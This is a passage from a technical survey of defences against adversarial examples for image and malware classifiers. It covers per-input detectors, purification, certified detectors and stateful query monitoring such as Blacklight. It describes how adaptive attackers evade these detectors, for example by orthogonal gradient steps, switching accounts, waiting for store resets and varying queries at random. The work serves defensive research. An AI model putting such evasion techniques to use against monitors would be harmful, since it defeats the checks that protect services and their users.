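The constraint has to cover every step from the features to the score. When Herzog and colleagues required non-negative weights only in the last layer of that neural network, the fully informed attack still succeeded every time, and the F1 score without an attack fell from 37.5 to 17.5. A buyer should therefore ask for proof that the whole model is monotone.

The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker who disguises a suspicious web address removes one feature and adds another, so the score may fall. The guarantee also doesn't cover instruction swapping, which replaces code instead of adding to it. Herzog and colleagues leave removal and disguise out of their tests because, they say, removing malicious features without breaking the malware is still an open problem, though they acknowledge that both are feasible.

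## Building a detector that checks each input

Unlike adversarial training and monotone scoring, a detector leaves the classifier unchanged. Almost every design computes a single score for each input and rejects the input when the score crosses a threshold. The designs differ in what the score measures and in how much access to the classifier the detector needs.

### Where the detector sits

A detector can examine the input before the classifier runs, read the classifier's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), or compare the classifier's outputs on several versions of the input.

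| Position | Extra work per input | If the owner replaces the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the classifier | One small computation, and no classifier run for rejected inputs | The detector still runs, but needs new tests |
| Inside the classifier | A small computation on top of the normal run | The detector needs retraining |
| At the output | One more classifier run for each extra version of the input | The detector usually needs only a new threshold |

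Many detectors that appear before the classifier in diagrams can judge an input only after the classifier has run on it. Some compare the classifier's outputs, and others use its predicted label to choose which training examples to compare the input with. These detectors protect whatever acts on the label, but they save no computing time on rejected inputs. A buyer should ask how many times the classifier runs for each decision.

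*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a front-end detector that reduces each image to 51 numbers. Thirty-nine describe how brightness changes across the image, nine describe its mix of coarse and fine detail, two describe edges and texture, and one measures its distance from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then labels the image as clean or altered. On test sets that were half clean and half altered, accuracy was at least 97.8% when the detector had trained on the same attack. A version that used boosted decision trees averaged about 95% on attacks it had not trained on, while two rival detectors reached at most 86%.

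None of these attackers tried to fool the detector. Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a straight line can separate clean from altered images in the space of the 51 features. But the proof uses both the clean image and its altered version to draw a new line for each pair, and a working detector never has both. The proof doesn't establish whether one line could separate all clean images from all altered ones. An attacker who knows the 51 features can try to keep them steady while changing the classifier's label.

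### A second network trained on altered inputs

The most direct way to build a detector is to attack the classifier, collect the altered inputs, and train a second network to tell them from the originals. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues did this in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), using a small network that reads one of the classifier's intermediate layers. The detector outputs the probability that an input has been altered and rejects the input if that probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

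Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra category instead. A ten-category classifier gets an eleventh output and trains on altered inputs labelled as category eleven. It rejects an input when the eleventh output is the highest. This avoids a second network but requires retraining the classifier. The same paper describes a statistical test that compares a batch of inputs with normal data, but the test cannot identify which input in the batch is altered.

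A detector that reads activations works only with the network it was trained on, so it can fail when the owner upgrades the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measured this using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector moved to a new network without adaptation had an AUC of 0.299, so it tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than altered ones.

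GraphRectify keeps the trained detector and learns a small correction that makes the new network's activations more like the old network's. The correction uses the old network's activations on the same input, so both networks must run every time. The tests covered three image datasets and four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and every attack targeted the classifier and the detector together. GraphRectify's AUC averaged 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch did better (0.789 against 0.764). At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify was correct on 70.8% of inputs and the detector trained from scratch on 66.5%, a modest gain for the extra computation of running a second network.

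Even these figures may be too high. GraphRectify's AUC was 0.836 under a one-step attack but 0.912 under a 100-step attack, although the longer attack should do at least as much damage. A likely reason is that the attack's objective was an equally weighted sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector. Only the first term can grow without limit, so extra steps may go into raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label instead of hiding the alteration.

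### Statistics of internal features

If an attacker alters an image of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", the image may produce activations unlike those of real dog images. Several detectors measure this difference using h(x), the list of activations that an input x produces at some layer.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measure how crowded the neighbourhood of h(x) is:

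density(x) = (1/n) Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

The sum runs over n training examples xᵢ whose label matches the classifier's prediction, and σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The detector rejects inputs whose density is below a threshold.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, look at the distances r₁ to rₖ from h(x) to its k nearest neighbours:

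LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

Neighbours at distances of 5, 8 and 10 give a value of about 3.3, while neighbours at 9, 9.5 and 10 give about 19. In the second case, the number of neighbours rises steeply over a short distance, as it does in a space with many dimensions. Altered inputs tend to have high values, so the detector rejects any input whose value is above a threshold.

The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee, Lee and colleagues' *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures the distance to the nearest class average:

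M(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average activation for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Suppose two activations vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 10. If both are 5 away from the class average, the first adds 25 to the score and the second only 0.25. The detector rejects inputs with a high score. Ma's and Lee's teams both compute their scores at several layers and train a simple classifier to combine them.

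These detectors need little beyond the normal classifier run, although the first two must store or sample training activations for comparison. They do badly when someone attacks them directly. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) searched for altered images that fooled both the classifier and a simplified Mahalanobis detector. Between 97% and 100% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector.

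A newer design replaces distances with a profile of how well an image matches many phrases. It protects vision-language models, which place images and text in a common space and measure how well they match. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare each image with 70 general phrases on topics such as animals, vehicles and food. They summarise the matches in 43 numbers, including how far the matches differ from those of clean images and how much they change after the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network turns these numbers into a score.

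When the attacker ignored the detector, the detector's AUC was between 0.91 and nearly 1 across three datasets, three image encoders and five attacks. It was at least 0.90 when the detector was trained only on PGD and tested on the other four attacks. When the attacker took the detector into account, the mean AUC fell to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The best competing distance-based detectors scored 0.693 and 0.752 under attacks designed against them.

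The detector runs the image encoder four times, on the original and three transformed copies. This took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a detector that checks only the model's confidence. The confidence check was sometimes better. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 0.970 against AutoAttack with one of the encoders, compared with 0.910 for the response profile.

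### Disagreement after simplifying the input

*Feature squeezing*, a method by Xu, Evans and Qi (2018), relies on the fact that many adversarial changes are fragile. The detector makes a simpler copy of the image, for example by using fewer colour levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It then runs the classifier on both versions and adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

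score(x) = Σ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(squeezed x)|

Suppose a classifier with two categories gives an unaltered image the probabilities (0.95, 0.05) and its simplified copy (0.93, 0.07). The score, which can't exceed 2, is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. For an altered image, the probabilities might change from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.15, 0.85), which gives a score of 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30.

To set the threshold, the defender needs unmanipulated inputs that the classifier did not train on. With 1,000 such inputs, the defender sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the 950th as the threshold. If that score is 0.35, a detector that rejects anything higher will reject 5% of these inputs. It would accept the first image above and reject the second. The same procedure works for any of the scores in this section, with the order reversed for scores such as density, where low values are suspicious.

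A threshold chosen this way controls only the false positive rate. The calculation uses no attacks, so the defender needs to test separately what share of them the detector catches. Setting a low false positive rate also requires many honest inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a target rate of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on the one or two highest scores, and a different sample could give a very different value. The honest inputs must also resemble those the system will receive, so the defender should repeat the procedure when the traffic changes.

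Feature squeezing usually combines several simplifications and takes the highest of their scores. The defender should set one threshold for this combined score, because three separate tests that each reject 5% of honest inputs could together reject as many as 15%. Each simplification also adds a classifier run. The approach suits images better than software, because rounding a program's bytes would break the program.

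### Reconstruction error

MagNet, described by Meng and Chen in a 2017 paper of the same name, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder trains only on honest images, so it should rebuild honest images well and others badly. If AE(x) is the rebuilt image, the score is the size of the difference:

score(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

The detector rejects inputs that score above a threshold, which the defender sets from unmanipulated images as before. This test runs before the classifier and needs no examples of attacks.

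Small alterations may barely change the reconstruction error, so MagNet has a second test that compares the classifier's probabilities on the input image and the rebuilt one. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each set of probabilities is from the midpoint between them. For the outputs in the feature-squeezing example, the divergence is about 0.0009 for the unaltered image and 0.23 for the altered one. This test requires running the classifier twice.

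### Repairing inputs instead of rejecting them

If an image passes both tests, MagNet gives the classifier the rebuilt version instead of the original. This is an early form of *purification*, which tries to remove an alteration before classifying the input. Purification suits services that cannot reject many inputs. But a system that only purifies always returns a label, so nobody learns that an attack took place.

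Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use an image generator for the repair. The first step adds random noise:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The value of a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original image remains. The generator then removes the noise in many small steps to produce an image like those it was trained on. For example, with a = 0.96, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. An adversarial change of 8/255 shrinks slightly to 0.031, less than a sixth of the noise, so most of its pattern should disappear. More noise removes more of the adversarial change but also more of the picture. The repair needs many runs of a large network for each image.

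Kassis, Hengartner and Yu reassessed this defence in *DiffBreak* (2025) and concluded that earlier tests had greatly overstated its robustness. Some tests had computed the gradients through the long repair process incorrectly, which weakened the attacks. With correct gradients, an attacker can steer the generator so that the repaired image has the features of the wrong class. This undermines the usual argument for diffusion purification, which assumes that the generator moves every image back towards its unmanipulated version.

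The earlier tests also purified each attacked image only once, although the result depends on random noise and an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the classifier independently has an 80% chance of labeling each submission correctly, ten submissions give the attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. Kassis and colleagues recommend purifying several copies and taking a majority vote. Voting restored some robustness, but it multiplies the computation required, and they also defeated it with a method adapted from attacks on deepfake watermarks.

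### Training the detector on attacks against itself

A detector that trains only on attacks against the classifier never sees an attack designed to evade it. Metzen and colleagues recognised this in 2017 and also trained their detector on attacks that targeted both networks. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, turned the idea into a general method called RADAR, which applies the min-max objective to the detector:

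min over φ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x + δ), y) + L(g(x + δ), "altered") ]

The classifier f stays fixed, and training changes only φ, the weights of the detector g. The attacker looks for a change to x that makes f mislabel it and g classify it as unmanipulated.

An attack must fool the classifier and evade the detector, and a step that helps with one aim may undo the other. Lapid and colleagues address this conflict with two attacks that Bryniarski and colleagues published in 2021. Selective PGD works only on an aim that the attack has not yet achieved. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of one network's gradient that lies along the other's. If the classifier's gradient is (3, 4) and the detector's gradient points along the first axis, the attack moves along (0, 4), which raises the classifier's loss without affecting the detector's, at least for a small step.

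Lapid and colleagues report that training on such attacks made six detector designs much better at recognising them, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training a detector doesn't change the classifier, so the classifier's own accuracy cannot fall, and a buyer should ask for the detector's false positive rate instead.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second classifier, the verifier, to check the first. The verifier starts as a copy of the original. In each round, an attack searches for images that cause the original classifier to give a chosen wrong label and also mislead the verifier, and the verifier is then trained to give those images their true labels. Each input's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the original classifier's answer. If the original labels an image "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. Each predicted label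 has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of unmanipulated inputs with that label exceed it.

The table shows the share of successful attacks that got past each detector when the attacker knew how it worked. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset | Honest inputs rejected by the verifier | Past the verifier, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Past the verifier, ℓ2 budget 3.0 | Past a simple confidence check, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
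|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 57% | 96% | 99% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 57% | 95% | 97% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 51% | 38% | 99.9% |

The verifier is clearly better than the confidence check, but it still missed more than half of the ℓ∞ attacks. If 100 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 inputs were ℓ∞ attacks, it would stop about 43 of them and reject about 550 legitimate inputs.

The ℓ2 results partly reflect the size of the budget. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a budget of 3.0 allows a larger change than the verifier trained on. Full-size STL-10 images have nine times as many values, and the same change per value gives a length of 5.2, which may explain why the ℓ2 attack did worse there.

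The attack used in training also pushes the altered image's internal activations towards a "signature" of the wrong class, a set of up to 256 activations typical of real images in that class. The signatures made the verifier less robust, although Vashagh and Razavi-Far had expected them to produce harder training examples. Without them, the share of ℓ∞ attacks that got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 fell from 57% to 51%. The signatures did improve its accuracy on clean images. Training against attacks on the verifier improved robustness far more, since 99.8% of attacks got through without it.

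### A detector with a guarantee

The results so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, prove that a detector can catch every attack of one kind, however the attacker constructs it. The proof uses a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change. A network f has a *Lipschitz constant* L if, for any two inputs,

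‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Moving the input by some distance therefore moves the list of output scores by at most L times that distance. The *margin* q(x) is the gap between the highest and second-highest output scores. If an attacker changes x by δ, measured by its ℓ2 length, and x + δ gets a different label, then

q(x + δ) + q(x) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

To see why, suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that the classifier reads it as a yield sign. Before the change, the score for "stop" was ahead of the score for "yield" by at least q(x). Afterwards, "yield" is ahead by at least q(x + δ), so the gap between the two scores has shifted by at least q(x) + q(x + δ). The change moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L · ‖δ‖. The gap between any two scores can shift by at most √2 times the distance the list moves, which happens when one score rises and the other falls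 by the same amount.

An attacker with a small budget can therefore barely cross the boundary between labels, and the altered image must have a small margin. The detector cannot see the original image, but q(x) is never negative and ‖δ‖ is at most ε. It can therefore reject any input z for which

q(z) ≤ √2 · L · ε

With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.42. The detector rejects an input with a margin of 0.3 and accepts one with a margin of 0.6. It rejects every successful attack within the budget.

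This rule also rejects every unmodified input with a small margin. Zhang and colleagues tested it on SortNet, a network whose design keeps L at 1. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 10.5% of unmodified images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. (Their discussion gives 35–41% for the guaranteed version at 0.5, but the results table shows those figures for versions without the full guarantee.) These budgets are small. An ε of 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than half a step out of 255.

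The rule is closely related to older guarantees for classifiers. Dividing both sides by √2 · L gives q(z) / (√2 · L) ≤ ε, where the left side is the standard radius within which no change can alter the label. The detector therefore passes only inputs whose labels are already guaranteed robust. Zhang and colleagues report that their rule rejects fewer unmanipulated images than a rule based on SortNet's own radius, which rejected 22% at ε = 0.1. The two rules would be identical if they used the same network, norm and constant, so the difference probably comes from how each method calculates the radius.

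For ordinary networks, the known limits on L are so loose that the detector would reject almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately around each input. Their basic detector works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the input z and record its label and margin q(z).
2. Attack z with up to ten small steps within ε, and stop if the label changes.
3. Measure m, the margin of the original label at the end of this attack. It is negative if another label has overtaken it.
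4. Estimate L as L′ = (q(z) − m) / (√2 · ε).
5. Reject z if q(z) + m ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

Putting the estimate from step 4 into step 5 gives q(z) + m ≤ q(z) − m, which simplifies to m ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an input exactly when its own small attack changes the label or produces a tie. This works because an image altered by at most ε is still within ε of its original, which has a different label. A perfect search would always find a label change in an altered image, but a ten-step search may miss it.

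A refined detector also moves the input towards higher margins and measures how far it has to go. It rejects everything that the basic rule would reject after the same small attack, and it can also reject some near misses. The share of honest images it rejects depends heavily on the classifier:

| ℓ2 budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary VGG16 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
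|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 20.0% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 32.8% | 15.4% |

In these tests, the refined detector caught at least 99% of successful attacks. On the vision transformer at ε = 0.1, a competing detector, A²D, caught 89.5% of attacks and rejected 11.2% of clean images. At ε = 0.5, A²D rejected fewer clean images than the refined detector but also caught fewer attacks. Adversarial training helps this kind of detector by moving clean images away from the boundaries between labels, so a defender can usefully combine the two.

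On ordinary networks, the guarantee covers only part of these results. It holds for an attack if the estimate L′ is at least as large as the value the proof requires, and calculating that value requires the original image. Researchers have that image in a test, but the operator of a live system does not, and so can't tell which rejections the guarantee covers. For the refined detector on ResNet-50, the guarantee covered 64–80% of ordinary attacks. Zhang and colleagues then tried an attack that maximised the margin of the wrong label. The detector still caught at least 97% of the successful attacks, but the share covered by the guarantee fell to 12–33%. A more thorough search for L′ raised that share to at least 92%, but took more computing time and produced more false positives. This attack did not directly look for images around which the defender's short search gets stuck, but another attacker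 might.

On ImageNet, the basic detector took 0.19 seconds per image and the refined one 0.42, compared with 3.76 for randomized smoothing. These detectors may be fast enough for content moderation, but Zhang and colleagues say that a self-driving car has only tens of milliseconds.

Even when L is known exactly, the guarantee does not cover changes larger than ε, or changes that meet some other limit but exceed the ℓ2 budget, such as a cropped logo. It also sets no limit on false positives. In a test with ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, the refined detector rejected 90.5% of honest images even at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. The guarantee does not cover unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and it does not protect a service against an attacker who wants honest-looking inputs rejected, for example to overload the people who review them.

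## Spotting an attack in preparation from a series of queries

The detectors in the previous section judge each input on its own. A service that runs its classifier on its own servers can also store past inputs and check them for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial example. Researchers call this *stateful detection*. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea.

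A series of queries can reveal an attack in preparation because most black-box attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which honest users rarely do. An attacker who cannot compute a gradient has to estimate it, usually by submitting many slightly different copies of one image and noting how the answers change. Other attacks start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, checking the label each time. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight such attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and found that they needed between about 1,000 and 67,000 queries per image on average.

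### The procedure and its design choices

For each query, a stateful detector takes four steps:

1. Convert the input into a fingerprint, a compact summary that changes little when the input changes little.
2. Compare the fingerprint with those of recent queries.
3. Raise an alarm if the new fingerprint is too close to the stored ones.
4. Store the new fingerprint, and delete old ones when the memory window ends.

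*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) compares four designs: the two above, PIHA (for images) and IIoT-SDA (for malware on industrial devices).

| Design | Fingerprint | Compared with | Store | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 256 numbers from a neural network | 50 nearest queries | One per account | Ban the account |
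| Blacklight | 50 hashes of parts of the image | Single closest query | Shared by all accounts | Reject the query |
| PIHA | Perceptual hash | Single closest query | Shared by all accounts | Reject the query |
| IIoT-SDA | Numbers from a neural network | 11 nearest queries | One per account | Reject the query |

The fingerprint has to match an attacker's slightly altered copies of an image without also matching different, benign images. Perceptual hashes, which websites use to find edited copies of a picture, can produce too many false matches. When Li, Shan and colleagues tried a common one, it wrongly flagged over 10% of ordinary photos and 67% of video frames. Comparing raw pixels is too slow, as checking one ImageNet picture against a million others took 23 minutes.

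### A separate history for each account

Chen and colleagues trained a network to give similar outputs for an image and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies. If e(x) is the network's output for a query x, the score is the average distance to the 50 nearest queries xᵢ from the same account:

score(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖e(x) − e(xᵢ)‖

A score below the threshold raises an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would raise one if they arrived in random order. After an alarm, the service bans the account and can clear its history.

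Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but each set off an alarm about once every 51 queries. One made 14,720 queries and raised 288 alarms, and the other made 325,200 and raised 6,377. An attacker would need a new account after each alarm. The best disguised attack succeeded 76% of the time but needed 97 accounts, compared with 12 when the detector measured distances between pixels instead.

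The memory window can also slow down an attacker who wants to avoid losing an account. If the service remembers queries for 100 hours and the attacker waits that long to avoid each of the 97 alarms, the attack takes over a year. If the service instead remembers the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with unrelated images. Doing so 97 times would take about 970,000 queries and cost about $1,500 at the prices Chen and colleagues cite, compared with $20 for an attack without the defence.

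If the defender bans an account immediately, the attacker learns which query triggered the detector. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying bans until the account reaches one of several preset query counts, which reveals less but lets the attacker make some extra queries.

All of this assumes that opening a new account takes money or effort. Li, Shan and colleagues show an attacker who switched accounts after each ban and completed the attack in 328 queries, of which the defence stopped six.

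### Blacklight's shared history

Blacklight compares each query with those from every account, so switching accounts does not help. Chen and colleagues' method is too slow for this. With a million stored queries, it took 12 seconds per query, while the classifier itself took 0.05 seconds. Blacklight uses hashes instead, which are codes that change completely if any part of their input changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, it works as follows:

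1. Add a secret random offset to each of the 3,072 colour values, wrapping round at 255, and sort the results into bands 50 units wide. Most tiny changes disappear at this step.
2. Put the values in a row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Hash each run together with a secret value.
4. Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

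Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, or 0.7%, and on average replaces about a third of one hash in the fingerprint. To avoid a match, an attacker has to change values throughout the image by enough to move them into different bands. The system indexes stored queries by their hashes, so search time hardly grows with the number of queries stored.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested the eight attacks on four image tasks, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. Detection usually took two to eight queries, but the slow-moving Boundary attack took 18 to 42. Blacklight flagged more than 96% of the queries in most attacks, but only about 64% of Boundary's queries on three of the tasks. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. A version for text detected three attacks on a film-review classifier by the second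 query, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

The researchers chose to reject suspected attack queries rather than ban accounts, so that a false alarm would block one request from an honest user instead of closing their account. Rejection works only if the detector catches nearly all attack queries, since every answered query helps the attacker. They also considered returning misleading answers, but this takes more computation and might accidentally give the attacker a correct one.

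The service must reset the store from time to time, and a patient attacker can wait until it does. In an earlier draft, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset. The fastest attack needed 1,092 resets, which would take about three years with daily resets or about 45 days with hourly ones.

### False alarms from honest near-duplicates

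Honest users also send inputs that closely resemble earlier ones. Security cameras produce similar frames all day, and people upload the same popular picture again and again. In malware scanning, a new version of a program may share most of its code with the last one.

Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet pictures. On Flickr photos, the rate averaged 0.37% across 20 search terms and ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". On video frames, it was 1.74%. But Li, Shan and colleagues had first removed exact duplicates, which made up about 1.3% of the Flickr photos and 5.7% of the video frames. If Blacklight had flagged all the duplicates too, the rates would have been about 1.7% and 7.3%.

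A service can handle exact copies separately by returning its earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information. This does not help with resized or compressed copies, or with successive video frames.

### An estimate for a million queries a day

Suppose a service receives a million legitimate queries a day and clears its stored fingerprints every night. It uses Blacklight's standard fingerprint of 50 hashes, each 32 bytes long, and its traffic resembles that in the ImageNet test.

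**Storage.** Each fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a day's queries take 1.6 GB, plus some space for the lookup table. Thirty days would take 48 GB. Chen and colleagues' fingerprint, with 256 two-byte numbers, would need about 0.5 GB a day.

**Accidental hash collisions.** The store holds 50 million hashes by the end of the day, which form about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ pairs. A 32-byte hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so two different runs of pixels will practically never share one. Hashes of 8 bytes would cut storage to 0.4 GB, but the service could then expect an accidental match about every five days. That rate takes into account that each fingerprint keeps only the highest 50 of an ImageNet picture's roughly 150,000 hashes, so the stored hashes fall in a small part of the possible range. These matches would still cause practically no false alarms, because an alarm takes 26 matches with the same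 stored image.

**False alarms.** The alarms therefore come from images that really are alike. At a false alarm rate of 0.37%, the service would reject 3,700 legitimate queries a day, and at the video rate of 1.74%, 17,400. If the service banned accounts, it could close up to 3,700 legitimate ones a day even at the lower rate.

Storing queries for longer would cause more false alarms. A million queries form about 500 billion pairs, so 3,700 false alarms correspond to roughly one match per 135 million pairs. If the service always kept the last seven days of queries, it would compare each new query with seven million others instead of an average of half a million. The false positive rate would rise to about 5%, or 50,000 rejections a day. This estimate assumes that images sent a week apart are as likely to match as images sent an hour apart. The real increase is probably smaller, because near-duplicates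 tend to arrive close together.

**Computing time.** The service receives about 12 queries a second. Blacklight takes 4 to 8 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image, so one ordinary processor would be busy less than 10% of the time. An ImageNet image takes about 400 milliseconds on the same processor, or 20 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

### The 2023 reassessment and the replies to it

Feng and colleagues found that all four designs in the table fail against attackers who adapt to them. Each rejection or ban helps an attacker learn which queries the system treats as too similar. The attacker can then choose queries just different enough to pass that still give useful information about the classifier. Standard attacks almost never succeeded against the best defences, but for each of the four designs at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. At commercial prices, the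 defence added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example. Against Chen and colleagues' design, attackers needed only 2 to 21 accounts.

Simple repairs did not help much. A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack succeeded more than 63% of the time. The best attack succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA running together. Feng and colleagues also considered returning random labels instead of rejecting queries, but a random wrong label may be what the attacker wants.

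Later designs try to make the similarity harder to hide. *AdvQDet* (2024) trains the fingerprint on disguised queries and reports detecting 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. Attack queries form a tree, because the attacker tries many variations around one image, moves a step and repeats. The method reduced the success rate of Feng and colleagues' attack to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, with a false positive rate of 0.04%.

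*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) also addresses false alarms. Its detector first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries, using a randomised comparison that is harder to probe. It then tests whether the classifier's scores within a group depend on earlier scores. Scores in an attack tend to drift because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, while scores for the paper's camera images showed no such pattern.

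| | Attack queries caught, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries caught, ImageNet | False positives, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's false positive rates are so high here because more than a quarter of the legitimate images were camera stills. The paper also defines the false positive rate in two ways, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. The new detector reacts more slowly, after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. A camera filming a gradually changing scene might also produce drifting scores.

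Lee and colleagues report that their detector resists Feng and colleagues' attack. However, that attack was designed to beat a similarity threshold, not to hide a tree of queries or a drift in scores, so these results are weak evidence that the newer designs would resist attackers who adapt to them. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight caught competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time, but a new attack evaded it by varying its queries at random.

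### Attacks that leave no trail

A stateful detector cannot detect the preparation of an attack on a substitute model, because the service receives only the finished adversarial example. Such attacks matter for Gmail's file-type classifier, discussed later. The detector also misses the preparation when a vendor ships the classifier to customers, as antivirus companies often do, because an attacker can test a private copy offline.

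Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with adversarial training on examples made for other models. This reduced the success rate of one strong transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but the error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), most deployed defences against model copying analyse one account at a time. A query store shared across accounts catches near-duplicates, but not the varied queries an attacker uses to train a substitute model. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for related activity across accounts on services that run AI agents. The monitor caught 81–87% of attack campaigns and flagged 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations, while one without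 shared history caught 75% and flagged 2.7%. It performed worse when the share of harmless traffic was larger.

Comparing queries can't reveal an attack made in a single attempt, and some attackers need few attempts. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier gets 8% of ordinary images wrong, so an attacker who will accept any error needs only about 13 unrelated pictures. The winners of the 2021 phishing contest described earlier made 320 queries over 42 days, an average of fewer than eight a day across ten different pages. If the service had cleared its stored queries every night, it would have held very little of that search at any one time.

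## Why detection is about as hard as robust classification

Many researchers have expected that detecting an altered input would be easier than labelling it correctly, just as a bank clerk can often see that a cheque has been altered without being able to read the original amount. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe that even the best adversarially trained models of the time struggled to exceed 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they suggest letting the model decline to answer when it is uncertain.

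Detecting manipulated inputs helps less than it seems to. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε can be converted into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but it would need no more training data than the detector.

Tramèr illustrates the result with two invented claims about CIFAR-10 that are equivalent if computing time is ignored. One team reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Another reports 90% at 8/255 for a classifier with a detector, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense. Most experts would doubt the first claim, because the best result at 4/255 was then about 79%. The second claim is harder to judge, because detectors had no comparable record of trusted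 results.

### From a detector to a classifier

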